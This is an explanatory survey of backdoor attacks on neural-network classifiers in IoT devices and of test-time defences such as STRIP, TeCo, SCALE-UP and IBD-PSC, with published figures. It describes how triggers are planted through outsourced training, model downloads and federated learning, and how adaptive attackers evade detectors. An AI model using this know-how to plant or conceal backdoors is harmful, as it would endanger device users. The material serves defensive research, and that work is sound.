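# Defending neural networks on Internet-of-Things devices against backdoor attacks

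## How backdoors reach networked devices and what a defender has to work with

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects with sensors, a processor and a network connection, such as doorbell cameras, activity trackers and vibration monitors on factory machines. Many of them use neural networks to interpret sensor data. Training a network takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing power, so device makers often buy, download or commission one instead of training their own. Anyone who handles the network on its way to the device can hide a behaviour in it that stays dormant until the input contains a pattern they chose. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, or sometimes a trojan.

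### Classifiers and backdoors

A neural-network classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, usually written $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and returns one score for each possible class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score:

$$F_\theta(x) = \arg\max_k \, [f_\theta(x)]_k$$

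where $[f_\theta(x)]_k$ is the score for class $k$. Training sets the parameters. A training program runs examples with known labels through the network, measures how far the scores are from those labels, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the total error. Nothing in this procedure separates a genuine regularity from a planted one. If enough of the training images show a stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit", the network learns that rule along with the rest.

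Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this on traffic signs. They started from a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and added falsely labelled copies that carried a small mark, roughly the size of a Post-it note. One network learned a yellow square, one a picture of a bomb, one a flower. All three read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked images their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested them on ordinary photographs would have seen little wrong. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (This was a single still photograph, not a test in a moving car.)

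The mark is called the trigger, and an input that carries it is a triggered input, which papers also call a "poisoned" or "trojaned" input. The class the attacker wants the network to output is the target label. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that exploit errors a network makes even when nobody has tampered with it. To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the network, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it.

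The attacker's target label can depend on the input's true label. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe this with a function $S$ that maps the true label $y$ to the label the attacker wants. In an all-to-one attack, $S(y)$ is the same class for every $y$. In an all-to-all attack, $S(y)$ varies with $y$. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits so that a bright mark in the corner changed the predicted label from $i$ to $i+1$. The network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended, while its error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, for instance on stop signs but not on warning signs.

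These differences matter because defences tend to assume the simplest case. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared earlier defences in *NNoculation* and found that most assume an all-to-one attack.

### Four measurements

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. For a detector that inspects inputs, the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags as triggered, and the miss rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. The counts in this table are invented.

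| | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 1,000 | 200 |
| Model gives the correct label | 940 | 8 |
| Model gives the attacker's label | not counted | 190 |
| Detector raises a flag | 20 | 184 |

Clean accuracy (CA) is 940/1,000, or 94%. The attack success rate (ASR) is 190/200, or 95%. The false alarm rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The detector missed 16 of the 200 triggered inputs, a miss rate of 8%.

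The value of an alarm depends on how common triggered inputs are, which neither detector figure reflects. If one camera frame in 10,000 carries a trigger, then at the rates above, 10,000 frames would produce about 200 false alarms and at most one true alarm. A false alarm rate that looks small in a paper can therefore make a detector unusable on a camera that records continuously.

Conventions also vary between papers. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude inputs of the target class from the ASR, since a correct answer on one of those would look like a successful attack. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula that covers the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, that formula gives even an accurate model with no backdoor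 an ASR near 10%. Abbreviations can also mislead. *STRIP* (2019), a paper on one such detector, uses FAR for the miss rate, not the false alarm rate, which it calls FRR.

### Routes onto a device

A firm that outsources training sends a network design and a dataset to a contractor or cloud platform and gets parameters back. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer accepts the network if its accuracy on a private validation set clears some threshold. A backdoored network can pass this check without the attacker seeing the validation set, because the set contains only clean examples. A malicious trainer can alter the data, the labels and the training procedure. Li and colleagues rule out only changes to the network's structure, which the customer specified and would notice if it changed.

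A user who downloads a finished model has no control over how it was trained. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained networks, with 39 models. An attacker could add a model or redirect a link by editing the repository's wiki. Twenty-two of the linked entries listed no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user verify a file. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack, but the lack of comments suggests that few users were checking.

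Users often retrain a downloaded model for their own task. This weakened the backdoor that Gu and colleagues tested but did not remove it. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. When they strengthened the backdoor before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on images with the trigger and 68.3% on clean ones.

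Some devices keep learning after installation, so an attacker can plant a backdoor through their sensor data. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) describes how this could happen in a factory. A compromised field device could feed patterned measurements into the data stream. Alternatively, someone could manipulate the stored examples that a gateway (the local computer that collects the readings) reuses at each update, so that every update reinforces the backdoor. An alarm for a critical fault could then fail to sound, and a machine could wear out unnoticed.

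*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) reports successful attacks on gait and human activity recognition, using three sensor datasets, and finds three standard defences largely ineffective. According to the paper, however, the attack does not modify the classifier. This makes it close to an adversarial example attack, so its results are weaker evidence about defences against trained-in backdoors than the title suggests.

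Backdoors can also enter through federated learning, in which many devices train one model together by exchanging parameter updates. *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, by Tang, Hu and colleagues, points out that a malicious participant can submit updates that carry a backdoor. An attacker can also tamper with a model after it is installed. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that need only one flipped bit in the device's memory.

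### Has it happened?

A limited search of research papers and attack catalogues, which did not cover the news, found no documented case of a trained backdoor in a connected product on the market. The measured attacks come from laboratories and researchers' own feasibility tests.

Several sources come close to being counterexamples. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the threat real in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year programme on the problem run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. But the example in their summary, a backdoored intrusion detector that lets an attacker's traffic through, is hypothetical.

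Research on phone apps comes closer to a field test. Researchers collected apps from Google Play and identified 54 that were vulnerable to a backdoor attack. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps* classifies the case as an "exercise". The site copies its record from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized and lists sensor platforms as possible targets. *MalModel* (2025) reports that its technique for hiding malware inside a model could attack 41% of apps with on-device models, which is also a feasibility result.

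Defenders can also use scanners that flag possible architectural backdoors, which sit in the structure of the network. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes such a backdoor as an extra path that ordinary inputs do not usually activate. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a vendor report whose title describes these backdoors as "Found in the Wild". A finding of this type can be just an automatic flag, which does not establish that anyone planted anything. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, a scan from July 2026, automatically marks a model published under Nvidia's name as "Suspicious" for a possible architectural backdoor.

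The figures for model-sharing sites are much larger. According to The Next Web (2026), the security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and counted about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The article is about malware, though, and a trained backdoor consists of parameter values, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and its failures in use look like any other misclassification. Even recovering a working trigger from a device would not prove sabotage. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows that triggers of the same form exist in models that nobody poisoned, as a by-product of flaws in datasets and training. Reese and colleagues report the same phenomenon, which they call "natural trojans",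 and trace it to shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these natural triggers as well, so a defender has reason to remove both kinds.

### What the defender has

Tang and colleagues describe edge computing as having three tiers. End devices produce the data, start tasks and handle the simple ones themselves. Nearby edge servers have far more processing power and storage, and manage the devices in an area. The cloud does the heaviest work, such as large-scale training, monitors the edge servers, and replaces those that fail or become malicious. A device can pass all or part of a task to a higher tier, but this takes time and bandwidth, and an outsider could intercept or alter the data in each transmission.

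The hardest devices to defend are those in the bottom tier, called thin devices here, which have little memory, computing power or energy. The owner of a thin device usually receives a finished model without its training data, and so cannot check that data for poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues use the term full control for the setting where the attacker also trains the model. The defender can then act only at test time, by examining the model's inputs and outputs and by running known clean examples through it. These examples form the clean validation set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled inputs that is large enough to check accuracy but far too small to train a good replacement model.

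The defender's other options depend on access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read and change the parameters, and so can prune or retrain the model. If a vendor offers the model as an online service, the defender typically has only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. Li and colleagues note that the user still controls each input before it reaches the model, and so can screen or alter it.

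Published defences do not always assume these limits. Veldanda and colleagues assume that the defender has white-box access and little clean data, but they explicitly place no bound on computation. Computation is also scarce on a thin device, so a method that works under their assumptions may need an edge server to run.

Waiting until the model is in use gives the defender a chance to see the real trigger. Before deployment, the defender has never seen it and must guess its size, shape and position from a vast number of possibilities. After deployment, as Veldanda and colleagues observe, an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to send inputs that contain the trigger. A defender who catches even a fraction of these inputs has samples to work from. Physical triggers may provide more samples, because an attacker may need several attempts to make one work. Abbasi and colleagues report that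 stickers, sunglasses and similar objects work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

Early attacks may succeed before this kind of defense learns the trigger. Veldanda and colleagues run the suspect model beside a partly repaired copy, use the copy's answer when the two disagree, and store the disputed input in a quarantine set. Across the backdoors they tested, the partial repair alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0% to 43%. The ASR fell to between 0% and 3% only after the quarantine set had grown large enough to learn the trigger from and the model had been retrained further. Triggered inputs that fool the repaired copy also escape quarantine, because both models give the attacker's answer.

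The approach also assumes that the attacker will send more than one triggered input. Someone who needs to unlock a single door once may send only one, and a detector has to recognise it without having seen an earlier sample of the trigger.

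## Testing an input by blending it with clean images

Defenders can look for a trigger's effect on the network even if they don't know what the trigger looks like. STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", blends the incoming image with a series of others and measures how confident the network remains. A photograph of a dog becomes hard to classify when blended with one of a truck. If the network stays confident whichever image is blended in, something other than the dog is probably determining the classification.

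### The procedure

*STRIP* sets out the test for image classifiers. For every incoming image, the device does the following:

1. It draws $N$ images at random from the clean validation set.
2. It blends each of them with a copy of the incoming image, as a weighted sum of the two, pixel by pixel.
3. It classifies all $N$ blends and keeps the probability that the network gives to each class.
4. It computes the Shannon entropy of each set of probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, and averages the $N$ results.
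5. It flags the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

The test doesn't use the clean images' labels or the network's internals, so black-box access is enough. However, it needs a probability for every class, and some services return only the predicted label.

Write $M$ for the number of classes and $y_i^{(n)}$ for the probability of class $i$ on blend $n$. The entropy of one blend, and the average that the device compares with the threshold, are

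$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i^{(n)} \log_2 y_i^{(n)}, \qquad H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it peaks when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes the maximum is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99 on some blend and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. The first class contributes 0.014 bits of entropy and the other nine together contribute 0.098, for a total of about 0.11 bits. On a second blend, the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits, for a total of about 1.30. A threshold of 0.28 bits on the average entropy, one of those used in the original experiments, would flag an input whose blends all resemble the first and pass an input whose blends all resemble the second.

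The test works because a typical backdoor lets the trigger determine the label regardless of the rest of the image. *STRIP* illustrates this with a handwritten 8. The network's predictions varied when a clean 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it classified every blend as a 7, the target label, when the 8 had first been stamped with a small square as the trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a study of how backdoors change a network's internal processing, has more direct evidence. It pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, and backdoored traffic-sign networks gave at least 98.7% of them the target label.

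However, the formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, rather than whether its answers differ between blends. If the network assigns ten blends to ten different classes, each with a probability of 0.99, their average entropy is only 0.11 bits, so STRIP would flag the input even though no two answers agree. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes STRIP's score as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which in this example would be the maximum, 3.32 bits. The original paper's version therefore also assumes that blending leaves the network unsure about clean inputs.

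### Setting the threshold without a trigger

The defender has no triggered inputs to calibrate with, but can choose the false alarm rate using clean inputs alone. *STRIP* runs the test on clean images, computes the mean and standard deviation of their entropies, and assumes they are normally distributed. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the entropy that 1% of that distribution lies below, which is 2.33 standard deviations under the mean. On one network, the clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts the threshold at about 0.27, close to the published 0.28 (the mean and standard deviation used here are rounded).

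The normal curve is only an approximation, because entropy cannot be negative. For a network that read digits, the mean entropy was 0.196 and the standard deviation was 0.074. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the threshold calculated from the fitted curve was below zero, so it could never flag an input.

In a follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, the same group (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) set the threshold without fitting a curve. They sorted the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs and took the 20th lowest as the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs more data. A defender with 200 clean images would have to use the second lowest entropy, which one odd image could change a lot.

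Either way, the defender chooses only the false alarm rate. The miss rate depends on how the unknown trigger behaves under blending, which the defender cannot learn from clean images.

### The original experiments

*STRIP* used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The researchers trained networks on these collections and planted all-to-one backdoors in them. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.86% for one digit network and 100% for the others. They then tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images on each network, with 100 blends per image. The table gives the results at a false alarm rate of 1%.

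| Images | Trigger | Threshold (bits) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Square of nine pixels | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits | Heart as large as the image | 0.0235 | 0% |
| Photographs | Small pattern | 0.28 | 0% |
| Photographs | Large pattern | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.081 | 0% |

The researchers write that a 1% false alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but in their own table they had to accept 3% false alarms to bring misses down to 0.75% for the square trigger. Detection was probably harder on digits because the network was already fairly confident about blends of clean digits, so its confidence on triggered blends could not be much higher.

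On the photographs, the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small pattern, the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among triggered images was under a hundred-millionth of a bit. There were no misses in 2,000 trials, so the true miss rate could be up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would still be excellent for any detector.

The researchers also varied the backdoor, using photographs throughout. When they made the small pattern up to 90% transparent, STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. When they planted ten triggers in one network, each with its own target label, the worst miss rate was again 0.1%. STRIP made no errors when ten triggers shared one label, or when the trigger was a cartoon picture spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. In the cartoon test, though, the lowest entropy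 for a clean image was 0.0035 bits and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024, so close that a few more test images could have made the two ranges overlap.

All of these backdoors assign every image containing a trigger to that trigger's label, whatever else the image shows. STRIP depends on this property, but the experiments barely vary it, though they cover many trigger sizes and shapes.

### What the test costs

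Using more blends gives a steadier average but takes longer. *STRIP* recommends increasing $N$ until the spread of the clean entropies stops changing much, which again requires only clean inputs. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate every triggered image from every clean one. Making the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 milliseconds to classify the original image alone.

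These times make the method look faster than it would be on a device with little computing power, because they were measured on a Tesla K80, a data-centre graphics card, which classified images in batches of 32. A processor that has to run the blends one at a time would need roughly ten times the original classification time, in addition to the classification itself. Veldanda and colleagues give a much higher figure of 1,000 network runs per input, although the original detection tests used only 100.

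### Text and speech

Many networked devices process audio or text rather than images, and Gao and colleagues adapted the test to both. Adapting it to speech was simple because two recordings can be added together much like two images. They used a network that recognised spoken digits, with a burst of background noise as the trigger.

For text, the researchers instead made copies of the input and replaced 70% of the words in each with the most distinctive words from other, clean texts. Their main triggers were sets of seven or ten words at fixed positions. A single trigger word would remain in only about 30% of the copies, so this version should work better against longer triggers. As expected, misses became rarer as the researchers lengthened the trigger from one word to 15.

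| Task | Type of network | Misses at 3% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | Recurrent | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, 10 classes | Recurrent | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, 10 classes | Convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 10 classes | Convolutional, raw sound | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, 10 classes | Convolutional, spectrogram | 5.45% | 7.80% |

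The headline average miss rates are lower, at 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech with 3% false alarms. The text figure equals the mean of 2.05% and 0.15%, which leaves out the recurrent network's 3.50% on complaints. The speech figure covers only the raw-sound network and excludes recordings on which the trigger no longer worked, which is defensible because a failed trigger does no harm.

With only two classes, STRIP's miss rate depended heavily on the source of the replacement words. On film reviews, it missed 10.3% of triggered texts when the words came from reviews of both classes, and 2.05% when they came only from the class opposite to the network's first prediction.

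The clean images used for blending need not resemble the device's usual inputs, though the threshold must still be set using clean inputs of the usual kind. Gao and colleagues blended traffic signs into photographs, and photographs into traffic signs, and missed no triggered images. They also tested a backdoored image classifier that other researchers had published. Its trigger was a white square of two by two pixels, and STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a 3% false alarm rate and 5.95% at 5%. This was the only image classifier they tested but had not trained themselves, and the only one on which STRIP missed any triggered images.

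### Retests on other backdoors

STRIP performed much worse in tests by a group that built its backdoors to differ from one another. Veldanda and Garg (2020) ran it at a false alarm rate of 3% in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, and Veldanda and colleagues ran it again at 5% in *NNoculation*. The backdoored networks have the same clean accuracy and attack success rate in both papers, so the papers almost certainly tested the same models and are not independent replications.

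| Backdoor | Images | ASR without a defence | Misses at 3% false alarms | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98% | 10.34% | 7.6% |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.51% | 18.42% | 16.11% |
| Red square and yellow triangle together | Photographs | 99.9% | 22.22% | 22.22% |
| Post-it note in varying positions | Traffic signs | 99.82% | 100% | 90.28% |
| Image filter | Traffic signs | 90.06% | 99.95% | 98.34% |
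| All-to-all | Digits | 95.91% | 99.22% | 98.39% |

Against the filter and the all-to-all attack, STRIP flagged fewer than 2% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones, so a flag was evidence that the input was clean. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught more of the triggered ones.

Veldanda and Garg explained the all-to-all result before presenting the numbers. STRIP assumes that a trigger leads to one label whatever else is in the image. If the device blends a triggered 3 with a clean 8, the network has evidence for both digits, so an all-to-all trigger could lead to either 4 or 9. The prediction is about as uncertain as it would be for a blend of two clean digits. *STRIP* does not claim to cover this case, since its threat model includes only triggers that work on any input.

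The failures with the Post-it note and the filter are harder to explain. Both are all-to-one attacks, so they satisfy the assumption that the all-to-all attack breaks, and neither retest paper gives a cause. A plausible conjecture is that blending stops the triggers from working. A filter changes the colours of the whole image, and mixing in an unfiltered image may make the result no longer look filtered. A Post-it note that the network learned as a solid yellow patch may become too faint when another image shows through it. The good results with transparent triggers are consistent with this conjecture, because in those experiments the network had learned the transparent version during training.

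The formula suggests another possible cause. If the traffic-sign network was highly confident about most blends of clean signs, the threshold would have been close to zero, and even a sign with a partly weakened trigger could have scored above it. Counting how many blends of a triggered sign still receive the target label would help distinguish the two explanations.

These results also undercut the main argument for STRIP's robustness. Gao and colleagues argue that stronger attacks are easier to detect, so an attacker can evade detection only by accepting a lower ASR. They expect the test to catch any backdoor that works nearly always, regardless of the rest of the input. The Post-it backdoor fits that description, with an ASR of 99.82%, yet STRIP missed at least nine in ten of its triggered inputs.

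Even where STRIP works, it can detect some triggers much better than others. Veldanda and colleagues trained one face-recognition network with three triggers that all led to the same label. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, STRIP missed 4.9% of the faces with sunglasses, 11% of those with lipstick and 53.7% of those with coloured eyebrows. Sunglasses cover more of a face than eyebrow make-up does, which fits the idea that fainter marks get lost in the blend. However, three triggers on one network are too few to establish this.

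### Triggers tied to a class or to a single image

The effect of a source-specific trigger depends on the rest of the image, which blending partly erases. *STRIP* tests a backdoor designed to make a network classify triggered images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse". It worked on 98.20% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. The triggered images had a different distribution of entropies from the clean ones. A defender with some triggered images for comparison could have used this difference, but the method assumes that the defender has none. The paper lists source-specific triggers as unsolved.

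*Demon in the Variant* found that the test separated clean and triggered images poorly when a traffic-sign network had a source-specific backdoor, because their entropies overlapped heavily. The overlap was smaller on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it has fewer classes. The trigger works best in a blend when the added image also comes from the source class. With one source class and equally common classes, about ten of 100 random blends would use a source-class image on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only two or three would on the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43.

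The researchers then told STRIP the source class, which no real defender would know, and blended inputs only with clean images from that class. STRIP still had to flag 54.2% of clean signs to catch 95% of triggered ones. The researchers attribute this to the blending, which damages the features that identify the source class even when both images belong to it.

The weakness also appears outside image classification. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) applied STRIP to a malware classifier, after checking the implementation on CIFAR-10. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random triggered sample has lower entropy than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.801 for an ordinary backdoor, and 0.486 and 0.396 for two versions of a selective backdoor designed to work only on chosen malware. At a false alarm rate of 3%, STRIP missed about 97%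 of triggered samples in all three cases, as random flagging would. A detector with an AUC of 0.8 can therefore be useless at the false alarm rates a defender could tolerate.

Attackers can also give every image its own trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports significantly higher entropies on large collections of photographs and faces for such triggers than for earlier attacks. Veldanda and colleagues found that STRIP failed against a nearly invisible trigger that slightly warps the image.

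There is less evidence on backdoors in a network's structure. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP against one such attack, using 20 images from a single class with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of them. With so few images, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Attackers who know about the test

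None of the backdoors in the retests needed special training against STRIP. An adaptive attacker can train the network so that blends of triggered images also produce uncertain predictions. The STRIP paper tested this attack on CIFAR-10. The modified network kept a clean accuracy (CA) of 86.61% and an ASR of 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became so similar that a threshold set in the usual way could no longer separate them.

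The researchers replied that the attack leaves a different trace. On the modified network, clean images always had entropies above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas the same kind of images averaged about 1.1 bits on a network with an ordinary backdoor. The clean entropies also no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who plots them while setting the threshold would notice both signs and could reject the model before using it. The researchers saw the same abnormal pattern on traffic signs.

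STRIP's developers tested this check against only one form of the attack, so normal-looking clean entropies do not prove that STRIP will work on a given model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) presents a different technique for manipulating the entropies and reports that it gets past STRIP. That attack also rewrites the network's parameters in memory while the network is in use, so a defender who plotted the clean entropies beforehand would have examined an unaltered model. The check still adds almost no work for a defender, since setting the threshold already requires computing those entropies.

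## Other tests that run while the model is in use

STRIP probably misses some backdoors because blending damages the trigger along with the rest of the image. Other tests also measure how the prediction changes when either the input or the network is altered, but they use alterations that should affect an image's ordinary content and its trigger differently.

### Perturbing or corrupting the input

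*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that adds the same faint pattern to every image. The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, a small change in pixel values that makes a network misclassify most images. The defender computes it once, from the suspect network and 300 clean images. The device classifies each incoming image with and without the pattern and flags the image if the label stays the same, because the pattern should change a clean image's label but not the target label produced by a trigger.

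The test runs the network twice per input and has no threshold to set. It needs only predicted labels while the model is in use, but the usual algorithms for computing the pattern use the network's gradients, so the defender needs white-box access during setup.

The researchers tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images from each of three collections, and ran STRIP on the same backdoors. The triggers were faint, at 15% to 50% of full intensity.

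| Images | Misses | False alarms | STRIP misses | STRIP false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.37% | 9.34% | 36.60% | 32.60% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.24% | 10.18% | 3.68% | 10.43% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.09% | 1.15% | 26.05% | 11.20% |

Xue and colleagues attribute STRIP's misses to the faint triggers, which become hard to detect when STRIP blends the input with other images. This supports the idea that blending also caused STRIP's failure on the Post-it note.

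Their own test raises too many false alarms for continuous use, with rates near 10% on the two datasets with ten classes and near 1% on the one with 43. These rates may reflect false alarms that fall almost entirely on one class. Universal perturbations often push most images towards a single label. If that label is the backdoor's target, triggered images will keep it, but so will clean images that really belong to the target class, and the device would reject nearly all of them. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not break down false alarms by class. A defender could check it by running the test on the clean validation set and counting the flags for each label.

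The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of perturbation. When the researchers computed a new one for each image, using three standard methods, detection fell as low as 65.22% and the share of clean images that passed fell as low as 41.92%. They explain that the easiest way to change a triggered image's label is to damage the trigger, which the test must avoid. With the universal pattern, detection stayed above 95% for triggers up to 80% transparent, and above 98% for triggers as small as two by two pixels. All the triggers were fixed patterns, and the experiments did not include an adaptive attacker.

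Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, use ordinary image damage such as noise and blur. Their test, TeCo, flags inputs that resist some kinds of damage much better than others:

1. The device classifies the image and notes the label.
2. It applies one type of corruption at increasing severity, from 1 to 5, and records the level at which the label first changes. If the label never changes, it records 6.
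3. It repeats this for 15 types of corruption.
4. It flags the image if the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels is above a threshold.

In an invented example with only five corruptions, a clean image might change its label at levels 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. The levels for a triggered image might be 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.45, because two of the corruptions destroy the trigger immediately and the others leave it working.

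TeCo needs only predicted labels, but it can take 75 extra network runs per input. The device can stop increasing a corruption once the label changes, so inputs whose label never changes take the longest. Using fewer severity levels made little difference to detection in most experiments, and a single level would need only 15 extra runs.

TeCo needs a threshold to separate clean inputs from triggered ones, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it requires no clean data is only partly true. In their tests with a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, TeCo had an average AUC of 0.969, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold fixed at 1, however, it classified only 65% of inputs correctly. The scores separated the two groups well, but the threshold was poorly chosen. A defender could use a small clean validation set to choose a better one.

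### Scaling the pixels or the parameters

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness. The score is the share of these brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\right], \qquad S = \{3, 5, 7, 9, 11\}$$

Here $C$ is the predicted label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the two labels match and zero otherwise. The device flags an input if its score is above a threshold. The test takes six network runs and uses only the predicted labels. The researchers measured a slowdown of about 5%, but they classified all the copies in one batch. A device that can only classify them one at a time would take about six times as long as for the original image alone.

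With five copies, the score can take only six values, so the defender has little control over the false alarm rate. If 8% of clean images kept their label in all five copies, any threshold that could flag an image would falsely flag at least 8% of clean images. A second version of the test compares an image's score with the average score for clean images of the same predicted class. With 100 clean images per class, this raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933.

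Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) also point out in *IBD-PSC* that brightening an image by multiplying its pixel values does not change black or white pixels, so a clean image made mostly of them keeps its label and causes a false alarm. In a triggered image, brightening can turn the area around a white trigger white too, which makes the trigger disappear.

Results on handwritten digits fit this criticism, since those images are mostly black and white. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SCALE-UP to look for poisoned digits in training data. When the largest class had twice as many examples as the smallest, SCALE-UP caught 98.9% of the poisoned digits and flagged 17.5% of the clean ones. When the ratio was 100 to 1, it caught all the poisoned digits but flagged 84.3% of the clean ones. Lin and colleagues attribute that increase to the class imbalance, and brightness cannot explain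 it. Fault detectors and security cameras also learn from data in which one class is far more common than the others, so SCALE-UP may wrongly flag much of their clean data too.

Hou and colleagues avoid the brightness limit by scaling the network's parameters. They use batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Each of these layers standardises the values it receives and then applies a learned factor $\gamma$ and a learned offset $\beta$:

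$$b = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the incoming values $a$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The defender makes several copies of the network. In each copy, the defender multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by a factor such as 1.5, starting with the later layers and including more layers from one copy to the next. A few clean images help to decide how many layers to change. For every input, the device averages the probability that the altered copies give to the label chosen by the original network, and flags the input if this average is high.

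The IBD-PSC test runs the original network once and each copy once. The copies differ only in their normalisation layers, so storing them needs little extra memory. But the test requires white-box access and separate batch normalisation layers. Software that prepares networks for small devices often merges these layers into their neighbours, so the defender may need the model file from before the merge.

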